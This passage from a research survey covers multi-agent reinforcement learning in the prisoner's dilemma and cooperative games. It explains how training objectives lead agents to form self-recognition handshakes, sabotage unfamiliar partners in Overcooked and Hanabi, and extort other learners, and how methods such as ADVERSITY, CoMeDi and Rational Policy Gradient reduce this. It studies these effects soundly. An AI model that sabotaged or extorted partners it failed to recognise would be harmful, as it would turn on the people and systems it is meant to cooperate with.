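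Au and Nau's program, DBS, waits to see whether a change in the opponent's behavior persists. It won at least three quarters of the noisy tournaments, although it had not been trained against this pool. However, it took six times as long to run as the noise-trained machine, and with its default settings it did not win when only 1% of moves were reversed.

### Training to take over a population

A different objective produced much less cooperative strategies from a similar pool. In Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, the aim was to take over a population. Their simulation, called a Moran process, works like this:

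1. Every player in a small population plays a match against every other player.
2. One player gains a copy of itself. Players with higher total scores are more likely to be chosen.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random.
4. The cycle repeats until only one strategy is left.

During training, half the population used the candidate strategy and the other half used one of 150 programs from the library. The candidate's score was its average chance of taking over. Knight and colleagues trained three finite-state machines this way (C stands for cooperate and D for defect):

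| Machine | Population size | Noise in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 12 | None | Opens with CCD |
| TF2 | 10 | None | Opens with CD, extended to CDD with a copy |
| TF3 | 8 | 1% | No handshake, tolerates a few defections |

The openings of TF1 and TF2 are handshakes, sequences of moves by which a player recognizes its own kind. If the other player makes the same moves, the machine then cooperates, and otherwise it almost always defects. Nobody programmed these handshakes into the machines, though people had written similar strategies by hand. Only one other program in the study got TF1 to cooperate, and that took about 20 rounds. TF2 cooperates with two programs that have a similar handshake and occasionally with a few others.

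When two copies of TF1 play a 200-round match, both cooperate twice, defect in round 3, and cooperate from then on, earning 598 points each. When TF1 plays tit-for-tat, it also defects in round 3, but tit-for-tat cooperates and so fails the test. If TF1 defects from then on, it ends with 208 points and tit-for-tat with 203. Two tit-for-tat players would have earned 600 each.

By the standard of average score against the library, this is a terrible result, and TF1 would have no copies to make up the loss. In a population it can still pay, because the handshake costs tit-for-tat even more than it costs TF1. The totals for a population of twelve show how much depends on the number of copies:

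| TF1 players | Tit-for-tat players | Total for each TF1 | Total for each tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2,288 | 6,203 |
| 6 | 6 | 4,238 | 4,218 |
| 11 | 1 | 6,188 | 2,233 |

A single TF1 player does badly. TF1 is slightly ahead when it makes up half the population, and when it makes up nearly all of it, a newcomer has almost no chance of taking over. Knight and colleagues found the same pattern across the library. In populations of 14, thirteen TF1 players held off a single newcomer 99.7% of the time. As the newcomer, TF1 ranked 46th of 164 strategies. The best newcomer was the 16-state machine that Harper and colleagues had trained for average score without noise. It took over the population 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a strategy with no advantage.

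A handshake makes an agent intolerant of harmless updates. If a developer replaces one of two TF1 players with a version that opens with three cooperative moves, the other treats it as a stranger and defects, even if the new version would have cooperated throughout. Passing the handshake doesn't bring lasting tolerance, because TF1 retaliates if its partner defects later. The next section covers handshakes in deep reinforcement learning.

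### How TF3 responds to a slip

TF3, the machine trained with noise, cooperates from the start with any partner that does the same. *Representing Evolved Sophisticated strategies using Tikz* (Glynatsi, 2017) gives its full set of rules, so we can work out its response to a slip move by move. The table starts after a period of mutual cooperation. The partner slips in round 1, and neither player slips again.

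| Round | Copy that slipped | TF3 | Tit-for-tat that slipped | TF3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | D | C |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | C | D | C | D |
| 4 | C | C | D | C |
| 5 | D | D | C | D |
| 6 | D | D | D | D |
| 7 | C | C | D | D |
| 8 | C | C | D | D |

TF3 does not retaliate in round 2 but defects in round 3, even though its partner has returned to cooperation. The outcome then depends on how the partner responds. If the partner is also TF3, it too leaves one defection unpunished, and the pair returns to steady cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection. Each player loses 5 points in total because of the slip.

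Tit-for-tat retaliates in round 4. TF3 then enters a state in which it defects for the rest of the match, whatever its partner does. The original defection was a slip, and TF3 itself provoked the retaliation that ended cooperation. *Understanding Sink State Formation in Finite State Machines Using the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Pipes, 2022) calls a state with no exit a sink state and finds that a machine's chance of acquiring one depends on the training method.

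TF3 exploits partners that never retaliate. If an unconditional cooperator defects once by mistake, TF3 defects every other round for the rest of the match, averaging 4 points a round to its partner's 1.5. But TF3 responds sensibly when a partner switches to permanent defection, cooperating for one more round and then defecting for good.

TF3 has no opening handshake, but after a mistake it still cooperates much more with a copy of itself than with tit-for-tat. Copies can recover from an occasional mistake, which is useful for taking over a noisy population.

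### The effect of the objective and of noise

The two projects drew opponents from the same library, in pools of similar size and variety, so a lack of variety can't explain the handshakes. Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the training objective, because finite-state machines trained for average score did not appear to develop any.

Strategies that remember only one round support this explanation. Training for average score produced a strategy with a 0.52 chance of cooperating after a defection. When Knight and colleagues trained for takeover instead, they typically got grim trigger. When they rewarded a strategy's lead over its opponent, the result cooperated 95% of the time after mutual cooperation and never otherwise. Training for average score doesn't penalize a strategy if its opponent earns more. The other two objectives reward keeping the opponent's score down, and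 forgiveness raises it.

The evidence on noise is weaker. TF3 trained with noise and has no handshake, but it also trained in a smaller population and has half as many states as TF1 and TF2. There is only one machine per setting, so the missing handshake could have a cause other than noise.

Noise is still a plausible explanation. With 1% noise, two copies complete a three-round handshake without error 94% of the time, but only about 2% of their matches finish all 200 rounds without one. For a machine like TF1, retaliating against later defections is therefore a larger problem than a failed handshake. Knight and colleagues expect handshakes to become less reliable as noise increases, but note that a designer can build one that corrects errors.

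### What winners have in common

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) looks for traits shared by the winners of the tournaments that Glynatsi and Knight analyzed in 2020. The entrants included the strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained. The main analysis of noisy play covers 1,150 tournaments in which at most 10% of moves were reversed. DBS had the best median rank, followed by the 16-state machine and the network trained with noise. DBS had done poorly in the earlier analysis, which included much higher error rates, so those rates do seem to explain its poor results there.

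The noise-trained machine also did well under other conditions. Its median rank was in the top 2% of strategies in fixed-length tournaments, noisy tournaments and tournaments with a random ending, and in the top 5% in tournaments with both noise and a random ending. Its counterpart trained without noise did slightly better in the two kinds of tournament without noise, but it fell to about the top 8% with noise alone and was not among the fifteen best strategies with both noise and a random ending.

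Tournament winners tended to cooperate after about half of the defections against them. In tournaments without noise, some winners never cooperated after a defection, but noisy tournaments of fixed length had no such winners. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore recommend generosity when there is noise and quick retaliation when matches are short.

Their statistics are mixed. Across all strategies, those that cooperated more often after a defection tended to rank lower, even with noise. In a regression that controls for other traits, this effect is much smaller in noisy tournaments than in standard ones (0.064 against 0.297), but the simple correlation is larger with noise (0.337 against 0.226). Many entrants may forgive too much, which would explain why strategies that forgive about half the time can win even though more forgiveness usually goes with a lower rank.

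A rate of one half can also come from a strategy that forgives at random, or from one that always forgives some opponents and never forgives others. Glynatsi and colleagues did not record sequences of two rounds, so their data can't be used to tell how often winners retaliated once and then resumed cooperating, which was often the best response in the earlier worked example.

### Opponents that do not learn

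The best strategy depends on the pool of opponents, and that pool has changed. Harper and colleagues trained most of their strategies on an older version of the Axelrod library that lacked DBS and several other opponents, and they note that the strategies are not automatically retrained as the library grows. The library now has more than 230 strategies, according to *Axelrod Documentation*. The 2024 analysis still used the versions from 2017.

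Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, evolved strategies against each other instead of against a fixed library. They simulated 100 agents that remembered up to two rounds, with 2% of moves reversed. Cooperation settled at about 81% of moves. It persisted with noise of up to about 15% and collapsed beyond that. Opponents change from one generation to the next, but the results don't show how an agent responds when its partner's policy changes during a match.

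The library offers little practice with such changes. Of the 176 strategies in the main tournament, only four are Q-learners, which update their estimates of what each move earns. Almost all the others are fixed programs, and every player starts each match with no memory of earlier ones.

Hardly any opponent could learn which defections a trained strategy tolerates and exploit them. For the four-entry table, a short calculation shows that constant defection doesn't benefit an opponent. The 64-entry tables and the networks are harder to check by hand, and a high score against fixed programs doesn't rule out that these strategies would tolerate some pattern of defections indefinitely.

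## When training for diversity teaches agents to sabotage strangers

Handshakes can also appear in purely cooperative games, where nobody gains by shutting a partner out. In these games, they come from a popular way of building training pools, which rewards each new partner for being incompatible with those already in the pool. Some researchers do this because different random seeds often produce nearly identical partners. An agent can earn the reward by learning a new way to do the task, or by sabotaging the task whenever it recognizes that its partner is a stranger.

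### Rewarding incompatibility

Some methods reward partners for acting differently in the same situation, but the differences can be trivial. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a walking robot that wiggles a finger at a different moment each time instead of learning a new gait.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, use the task's own reward instead. If two teams can swap members without losing reward, they probably share a convention. Their method, LIPO, trains several teams of two at the same time, and each team A maximizes

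J(A, A) − λ × (highest J(A, B) among the other teams B).

J(A, A) is team A's average reward in self-play. J(A, B) is the average reward in cross-play, where one member of A plays with one member of B. λ sets how much cross-play counts.

The method does produce variety. In a game of meeting at landmarks, Charakorn and colleagues found that a pool of four teams covered every landmark. In a version of Overcooked with many recipes, eight teams from one run specialized in a range of dishes, though two chose tomato and carrot salad and two chose chopped lettuce. The objective can favor such duplicates. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game with four corners to reach, in which a pool that covers two corners twice always scores higher on LIPO's objective than one that covers all four.

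The more serious flaw is that sabotage lowers cross-play reward more cheaply than a new convention does. Suppose the pool contains one team of cooks that earns 200 points, and λ is 0.5. A new team could take any of these routes:

| New team | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks the same way | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Cooks in a new way | 200 | 80 | 160 |
| Cooks the same way after a handshake, otherwise blocks the kitchen | 195 | 0 | 195 |

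The third team scores highest without learning anything new about cooking. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a handshake such a team might use. One cook puts a plate in a strange place. If its partner is a copy of itself, the partner picks up the plate and both start cooking. A stranger keeps fetching onions instead, and the first cook then sabotages the game.

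This is self-sabotage, where an agent acts against its own reward in the game because the training objective favors a low joint score. On a conference poster, Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act adversarially toward anyone who behaves differently, and that such agents might refuse to go along with a human user.

### ADVERSITY and hidden cards

Cui and colleagues measured the problem in Hanabi. Their baseline, a simplified LIPO, trained a new agent to differ from one existing agent. The new agent played a quarter of its training games with the existing agent, receiving reversed rewards, and the rest with a copy of itself.

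A sabotage here means playing a card that earlier hints have shown to be unplayable. The baseline agents averaged between 1.1 and 2.4 sabotages a game with the agent they had trained to differ from. They averaged 1.6 with agents they had never met in training, so they had learned to sabotage strangers in general. A strong Hanabi agent playing with a copy of itself makes about 0.06 such moves a game.

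ADVERSITY, the remedy Cui and colleagues propose, relies on Hanabi's hidden cards, because many different deals are consistent with the same history of play. At each step, the algorithm simulates a short continuation of the game without changing the real one. With a probability that starts at 25%, it samples a deal that would make sense if the existing agent had made all the moves so far, lets that agent move next, and reverses the reward. Otherwise, it samples a deal using an earlier version of the new agent, lets a copy of the new agent continue, and keeps the normal reward.

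Any history can therefore lead to either partner, so the agent can't use the history to decide whether to sabotage. It has to find moves that its own copy understands and the existing agent misreads. The table shows the results for agents trained to differ from Rank Bot, which prefers hints about a card's rank. The maximum score is 25.

| Partner | Baseline | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 2.18 |
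| Color Bot, which prefers hints about color | 1.07 | 19.76 |
| Clone Bot, an imitation of human players | 0.81 | 9.76 |
| OBL, which avoids arbitrary conventions | 0.43 | 20.39 |

The ADVERSITY agent had learned to use color hints to mark playable cards, so it worked well with Color Bot and badly with Rank Bot. Sabotages fell to 0.1 a game or less. But the method takes a lot of computation, and it needs hidden information, which Overcooked doesn't have.

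### CoMeDi and mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi for games where everything is visible. It adds one team at a time and penalizes the new team for the cross-play reward it earns with the most compatible earlier team. Training is more stable than with LIPO because the earlier teams stay frozen, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025).

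To discourage handshakes, CoMeDi also uses mixed-play. For a random part of the episode, the actions come from a random mixture of self-play and cross-play. Then, without notice, the new agent is playing with its own copy until the end, and training rewards it for doing well from that point. An agent that has started to sabotage because its partner failed the handshake loses reward after the switch. The full objective is

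self-play reward − α × cross-play reward + β × mixed-play reward.

Sarkar and colleagues varied β in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces, must move every turn, and score when they land on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The table shows how the second team in the pool behaved.

| β | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
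|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the team sometimes jumped off the beam to spoil a stranger's game. With β = 0.5, it scored perfectly with its own copy and showed no open sabotage. With β = 1.0, it became too similar to the first team, matching its moves exactly in about a quarter of games. So the method works here, but only if the designer finds a suitable weight β.

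### Why hiding the partner's identity can fail

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that concealment doesn't address the underlying incentive. They give an example with only one move, in which both players receive the payoff shown:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two good conventions are A with C, and B with E. Each earns 1, and swapping members between the teams earns 0. If the player who chose C switches to D, that team's self-play reward drops to 0.9, but a swap can now pair B with D, which gives both players −1. If the objective is average self-play reward minus λ times average cross-play reward, the original pair of teams scores 1 and the sabotaging pair scores 0.95 + 0.5λ, so the sabotaging pair scores higher whenever λ is above 0.1.

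The player doesn't need to recognize anyone to do this, because there is no history to read. A smaller λ would remove the incentive, but a designer wouldn't know the right value in a complicated game.

D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so no partner could make D a sensible choice. Lauffer and colleagues turn this into a rule. Each agent i may pursue any training objective O, but its policy has to be a best response to at least one policy that its partner could play:

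maximize O(π₁, …, πₘ), subject to πᵢ being a best response to some π′.

They call this rationality-preserving policy optimization. In the example it rules out D and leaves the two good conventions.

The rule also changes what an agent learns from an adversary. Suppose a "victim" chooses a row to maximize its reward and an adversary chooses a column to minimize it. These payoffs fit Lauffer and colleagues' description of their example:

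| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always plays E, which gives the victim −1 whatever it does, so the victim learns nothing. The rule excludes E because E is never a best response. The adversary then has to choose between C, the best reply to A, and D, the best reply to B. If the victim plays A with probability q, it earns q against C and 1 − q against D. The adversary picks whichever gives the victim less, so the victim does best by playing A and B equally often, which earns it 0.5 against either.

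### Rational Policy Gradient

Checking a neural network's policy against every possible partner would be impractical. Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), the algorithm Lauffer and colleagues propose, gives each adversarial agent a special training partner called a manipulator. The agent tries only to maximize its reward with its manipulator. The manipulator tries to act so that what the agent learns serves the adversarial objective. In the last example, a manipulator that wants the adversary to play D can play B. It can't teach the adversary to play E, because playing E is never worthwhile.

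One round of training works like this:

1. Copy each agent and let the copy learn for a few steps with its manipulator.
2. Have the updated copies play with each other and measure the adversarial objective.
3. Adjust each manipulator in the direction that most improves the objective, taking into account how its behavior changed what the copy learned.
4. Let the original agents take one ordinary learning step with their manipulators.

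With a single learning step, and writing θ for the agent's parameters and m for the manipulator's, the updates in steps 1 and 3 are

θ′ = θ + a·∇U(θ, m), with the gradient taken over θ,

m ← m + b·∇O(θ′), with the gradient taken over m.

U is the agent's reward with its manipulator, and a and b are learning rates. The manipulator affects O only through θ′, through the agent's learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In the neural-network experiments, the agents also trained a little with the partners they would later face. Otherwise a manipulator could lower cross-play reward simply by keeping its agent unprepared for them. After training, the developer discards the manipulators.

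Lauffer and colleagues compared RPG with CoMeDi and with plain adversarial diversity, which rewards high self-play and low cross-play without any safeguard. These are the rewards in a small Overcooked kitchen:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

Agents trained with the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. Judged by cross-play alone, they seem to have found incompatible ways of cooking. The RPG agents worked perfectly with each other, which suggests that this kitchen allows hardly any conventions that really clash.

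In another game, two agents collect red or green coins and earn a reward when they meet and their coins match. RPG produced agents that preferred different colors. When Lauffer and colleagues paired these agents, each first gathered its own color, then fetched a matching coin when the colors differed, earning part of the reward. CoMeDi's cross-play reward fell to zero. When the researchers added a square that took points from both players whenever either stood on it, CoMeDi agents learned to stand there in cross-play.

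These results show only that mixed-play can fail. A kitchen with almost no real variety is an especially hard test for a method that requires diversity, and the Balance Beam results suggest that the outcome depends on β.

RPG is also useful for finding weaknesses. A self-play agent that earned 240 points with a copy of itself earned 4.6 with an adversary trained by RPG. The self-play agent relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went counterclockwise, which is also reasonable.

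Training agents against such adversaries made them more robust. In a version of the coin game where players can't see each other, a self-play agent scored 0.98 in training but 0.16 against partners chosen to expose its weaknesses. Agents from two kinds of adversarial training with RPG scored 0.72 and 0.84 against partners chosen the same way. Agents trained for diversity with RPG scored only 0.25, so avoiding sabotage did not by itself make them robust.

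RPG takes roughly three times as long as adversarial diversity, which takes about twice as long as self-play. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that RPG always finds rational policies. The rule also seems to leave a loophole, because a best response can still do anything in situations that its partner never creates. An agent that loses no reward by performing a handshake could therefore be a best response to its own copy and still sabotage everyone else. The extra practice with actual partners discourages this, because the agent loses reward there if it sabotages them.

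The rule doesn't prevent aggression in mixed-motive games either. In Lauffer and colleagues' version of chicken, the adversary always went straight and forced the victim to swerve, with or without RPG. The rule allows this because going straight is the best response to someone who swerves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always-defect satisfies the rule because it is a best response to always-cooperate, and grim trigger satisfies it because, for patient players, it is a best response to tit-for-tat. RPG rules out policies that wouldn't make sense with any partner, so it still allows policies that retaliate at the first defection.

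### Alternatives to a low cross-play score

Researchers still use the older objectives. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) generates teammates with BRDiv, which rewards a partner for doing badly with the agents trained as best responses to other partners.

One alternative is to require teammates to be competent throughout the game. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) alternate between training an agent and generating teammates that it handles badly but that a better partner could work with. They prove that a large enough bonus for success with the best partner guarantees a teammate's competence from the start of the game. But the teammate can still become incompetent in situations that arise only with the agent in training. ROTATE therefore requires competence in every situation visited during training. Its agents did significantly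 better than the baselines with unfamiliar teammates in Overcooked and a foraging game.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead limit the adversary's choices. They train a generative model on recordings of cooperating agents and then freeze it, so the adversary can only search among the playing styles the model produces. In Overcooked tests with people, the resulting agent outperformed five alternatives. The protection depends on the recordings, because the model can imitate any sabotage they contain and may not produce good styles they lack.

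A 2026 method does without a pool. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, have each agent prepare for the worst of the policies close to its partner's current one. If x is the agent's policy and y its partner's, the agent maximizes

the minimum over p of [U(x, p) + distance(p, y)/τ],

where p is a possible partner policy and a larger τ allows for bigger departures from y. This is closer to preparing for a policy shift than any of the pool-building methods.

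In their example, two robots push an object toward a target, and each is penalized for its own effort. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, relying on the other for the rest, and the object stops two thirds of the way. Moderate risk aversion raises each share to 40% and leaves both robots better off. Even more risk aversion makes them work too hard.

This seems to contradict the stag hunt result of Ganguly and colleagues, where caution made cooperation harder. The results differ because a robot can push harder if its partner slackens, while a hunter can't catch a stag alone. Qu and colleagues also found that risk aversion lowers performance in some games.

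### What the final agent learns from saboteurs

Developers usually deploy a separate agent, trained after the pool to score well with every partner in it. Sabotage would lower this agent's own reward, so it has no reason to copy the habit. Charakorn and colleagues expected it to learn instead to go along with whatever its partner is doing. In their Overcooked tests, agents trained with a LIPO pool were indeed more robust.

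Sarkar and colleagues' study with 25 people provides some further evidence. It compared final agents built from different pools in an Overcooked kitchen:

| Final agent | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi pool with mixed-play | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi pool without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| Pool that rewards different actions | 2.24 |
| Self-play, no pool | 2.08 |

For comparison, people paired with an expert human scored 3.25. The agent from the pool without mixed-play did slightly better than the self-play agent, and some players described it as sometimes confused rather than obstructive. However, these final agents learned by imitating games that each team played with its own copy, so their training included no sabotage.

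Wang and colleagues point out that a partner that ruins the game whatever the agent does provides little information about how to cooperate. A final agent that plays with saboteurs might learn their handshake if it can discover it. If it can't, nothing in those games rewards it for continuing to try, and it may learn to give up on any partner that starts badly. This prediction is an inference, and I know of no experiment that isolates the effect.

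Task counts from Teiletche and colleagues show no general refusal to cooperate. With a partner that only fetched dishes and served, their agent trained on a CoMeDi pool put 12.8 onions in the pot per episode, while one trained on a self-play pool put in none. With a partner that only loaded the pot, the CoMeDi-trained agent served almost no soup. The counts can't show whether it had learned to give up or had never learned to serve.

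### When a familiar partner becomes a stranger

A developer could also deploy a member of the pool directly. If that agent sabotages anyone who doesn't behave like its own copy, it might also sabotage a familiar partner that has been updated. None of these studies tested this by changing a saboteur's partner partway through a game.

Cui and colleagues do provide evidence about replacement between games. For each combination of method and existing agent, they trained three agents, changing only the random seed, as a developer might when retraining a model. Baseline agents trained to differ from Rank Bot scored 23.86 with their own copies but 0.64 with one another. The corresponding ADVERSITY agents scored 24.22 with their own copies and 24.09 with one another, so one could replace another with hardly any loss. When the existing agent was OBL, however, ADVERSITY agents scored 24.11 with their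 own copies but 8.33 with one another. Low scores between retrained agents can come from misunderstanding as well as sabotage, and Cui and colleagues did not report sabotage counts for these pairs.

An agent's response to a partner that changes mid-game probably depends on when the agent checks its partner's identity. If it checks only the opening moves, it may not react to an update in round 51. If it keeps checking, any unfamiliar move, even a harmless or helpful one, could set off sabotage, whereas grim trigger retaliates only after a defection. The baseline agents in Hanabi never encountered such a change in training, because each game had the same partner throughout.

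Mixed-play gives the agent some practice with policy shifts. After a stretch of odd behavior from its partner, the agent finds that cooperation brings reward again, which may teach it to tolerate a temporary lapse. But the partner after the switch is always a copy of the agent, so the agent learns to resume cooperation when familiar behavior returns and gets no practice with a partner whose behavior has changed permanently.

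## Training against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners

Most of the partners described so far keep a fixed policy after training, but a pool can also include partners that keep learning alongside the agent. Weis and colleagues combined both kinds in the prisoner's dilemma, and their agents learned to cooperate with one another even though each tried only to maximize its own reward. Whether that cooperation would survive a change in one of the partners depends partly on how it arises.

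### The mixed pool

Weis and colleagues use smaller payoffs than the tournaments do:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 for each | −1 for the agent, 2 for the partner |
| **Agent defects** | 2 for the agent, −1 for the partner | 0 for each |

A learner plays half its 100-round episodes against another learner and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learner isn't told which kind of co-player it faces, so it has to infer this from the moves.

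Weis and colleagues tried two algorithms, with 10 random seeds, and the learners converged to cooperation with each other under both. Without the fixed strategies, they converged to mutual defection. They also converged to mutual defection when the pool stayed the same but each learner received its co-player's identity at the start, given as the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a row of zeros for another learner.

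Variety in the pool is therefore not enough to produce cooperation, because the learner must also need the history of play to identify its co-player. Weis and colleagues argue that this need leads the agent to learn in-context adaptation, where it adjusts to its co-player within an episode while its network's weights stay fixed. They tried only one mixture, half and half, so their results don't show how much variety is enough.

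### Two learning algorithms

The simpler algorithm is the standard Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C). A network with memory reads the episode so far, gives a probability for each move, and estimates the reward still to come. After each batch of games, training makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than estimated and less likely if it led to less.

Weis and colleagues designed the other algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). Its network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. It first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option and estimates the reward. It then picks each move with a probability proportional to

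(predicted probability of that move) × exp(β × estimated reward).

With β set to 0.01, an advantage of 10 points raises the odds of a move by only about 10%. After 20,000 games, a new network trains on all the games collected so far and learns to predict the slightly improved play. This cycle runs 30 times. The idea comes from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world.

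### Learning-aware agents

The explanation that Weis and colleagues tested comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), in which Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with the same payoffs. A naive learner sees only the current episode and updates its policy after every batch of episodes. A learning-aware agent remembers many episodes in a row, so it can see how its own behavior changes what the naive learner does later, and it trains on the total reward across those episodes.

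A naive learner updates on B games played side by side, so a move in one of them affects how it later plays in all B. The learning rule that Meulemans and colleagues derived credits each move with

(remaining reward in this game's current episode + reward from later episodes in all B games) / B.

Rules that gave too much weight to the current episode led the whole group to defect.

With the correct weighting, learning-aware agents extorted naive learners by rewarding cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile and keeping the larger share. But when two extorters trained against each other, both became cooperative. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents ended up defecting. In those groups, no agent saw another learn during play, so none could learn from experience that defecting now would make others cooperate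 less later.

Meulemans and colleagues found the same balance in an older method called LOLA, in which each agent calculates how its co-player will learn over the next steps. The agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, both attempted extortion and earned little.

The results also held in a game where two players pick apples and have to clean a river to make more apples grow. Either player can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained with other methods.

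### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues wanted to show that agents don't have to be divided into naive and learning-aware ones. They argued that an agent that adapts within an episode can be extorted just as a naive learner can, and that the same agent can learn to extort others through the slower changes to its weights. They tested each step separately.

They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies. When they tested it against a particular strategy, it identified that strategy and switched to the best response within the episode.

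They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its readiness to adapt so that it cooperated on unequal terms. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 points a round. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, more than the 1 point that steady mutual cooperation yields, but its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated trick that worked on that particular opponent.

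Finally, Weis and colleagues paired two extorters and let both keep learning. Each pressured the other into cooperating more within the episode, and the weight updates then reinforced that cooperation. The PPI agents became cooperative. The A2C agents, run with five seeds, also moved toward cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. A2C did reach cooperation in the full mixed pool, so the fixed strategies may help keep it stable, although the two experiments also used different training settings.

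Lee and colleagues provide separate evidence that the same training can produce both extortion and cooperation. Their agent cooperated with copies of itself but exploited a naive learner. When they replayed the games with the agent using its final policy from the first match onward, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, compared with the 92.9% it had reached originally. The agent's success therefore depended on how its policy changed as the other player learned, not only on its final policy.

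### Extortion as a cost of tolerance

An agent that keeps cooperating after a defection because cooperation still pays is tolerant, but it is also easy to extort. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, give the standard definition. An extorter plays so that, over a long game,

extorter's payoff − P = χ × (co-player's payoff − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, which is above 1, sets how unequal the split is.

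With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues and χ = 2, one such policy is very short: cooperate with probability 0.8 if the co-player has just cooperated, and never if it has just defected. The long-run payoffs per round against this extorter are:

| Co-player's policy | Extorter | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 0.86 | 0.43 |
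| Always defect | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes its own reward gives in to the extorter and always cooperates. While it does, the extorter looks exactly like a tit-for-tat partner that makes the wrong move by mistake in one round out of five. Forgiving every defection is the best response to both, as long as neither changes its policy. The agent could tell them apart by defecting a few times, because the tit-for-tat partner would sometimes cooperate by mistake in reply and the extorter never would. But knowing which one it faced wouldn't change the agent's best response.

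The agent should act differently if the extorter can learn. Against generous tit-for-tat, the extorter earns 0.86 points a round, but it would earn 1 by always cooperating. Chen and Fu call policies like this "unbending", because an extorter that seeks the highest payoff does best against them by offering an equal split. The unbending player gives up 0.17 points a round (0.43 instead of 0.60) until the extorter learns to offer that split. An agent trained only on fixed strategies has no reason to accept this loss, because none of its partners ever changes strategy.

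People often resist extortion even when doing so lowers their own earnings. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extorter or a generous co-player. The extorters outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous players did, because participants refused to cooperate fully with them. This refusal reduced the participants' earnings and reduced the extorters' even more.

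Theoretical work suggests that the problem goes beyond these networks. According to *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), some learning algorithms with good guarantees against any fixed strategy can lose a great deal to an opponent that varies its play over time. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) describes a game in which a player faces one of two adaptive partners without knowing which. The player can guarantee itself at most 1.5 points on average, though the right strategy from the start would have earned 2.

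### Uncertainty about motives

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used a different method to get agents to reciprocate. During training, the weight each agent gives to the others' rewards changes randomly between episodes. Each agent sees only noisy versions of these weights, and the amount of noise differs between agents.

Baker's payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 4 and −2 when only one player defects. Suppose an agent gives its partner's reward a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. If the partner cooperates, the agent values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 4 − 6w. If the partner defects, it values cooperating at 6w − 2 and defecting at 0. So in any single round, an agent with w above one third prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does. Some training partners have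 good reason to cooperate and others don't, and an agent that can't see which kind it has must judge by the partner's actions.

Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary selfish game, with no shared reward and no noise, over 10 runs. Agents trained without the method always defected. Agents trained with it cooperated with one another and defected more against an always-defect player than against an always-cooperate player.

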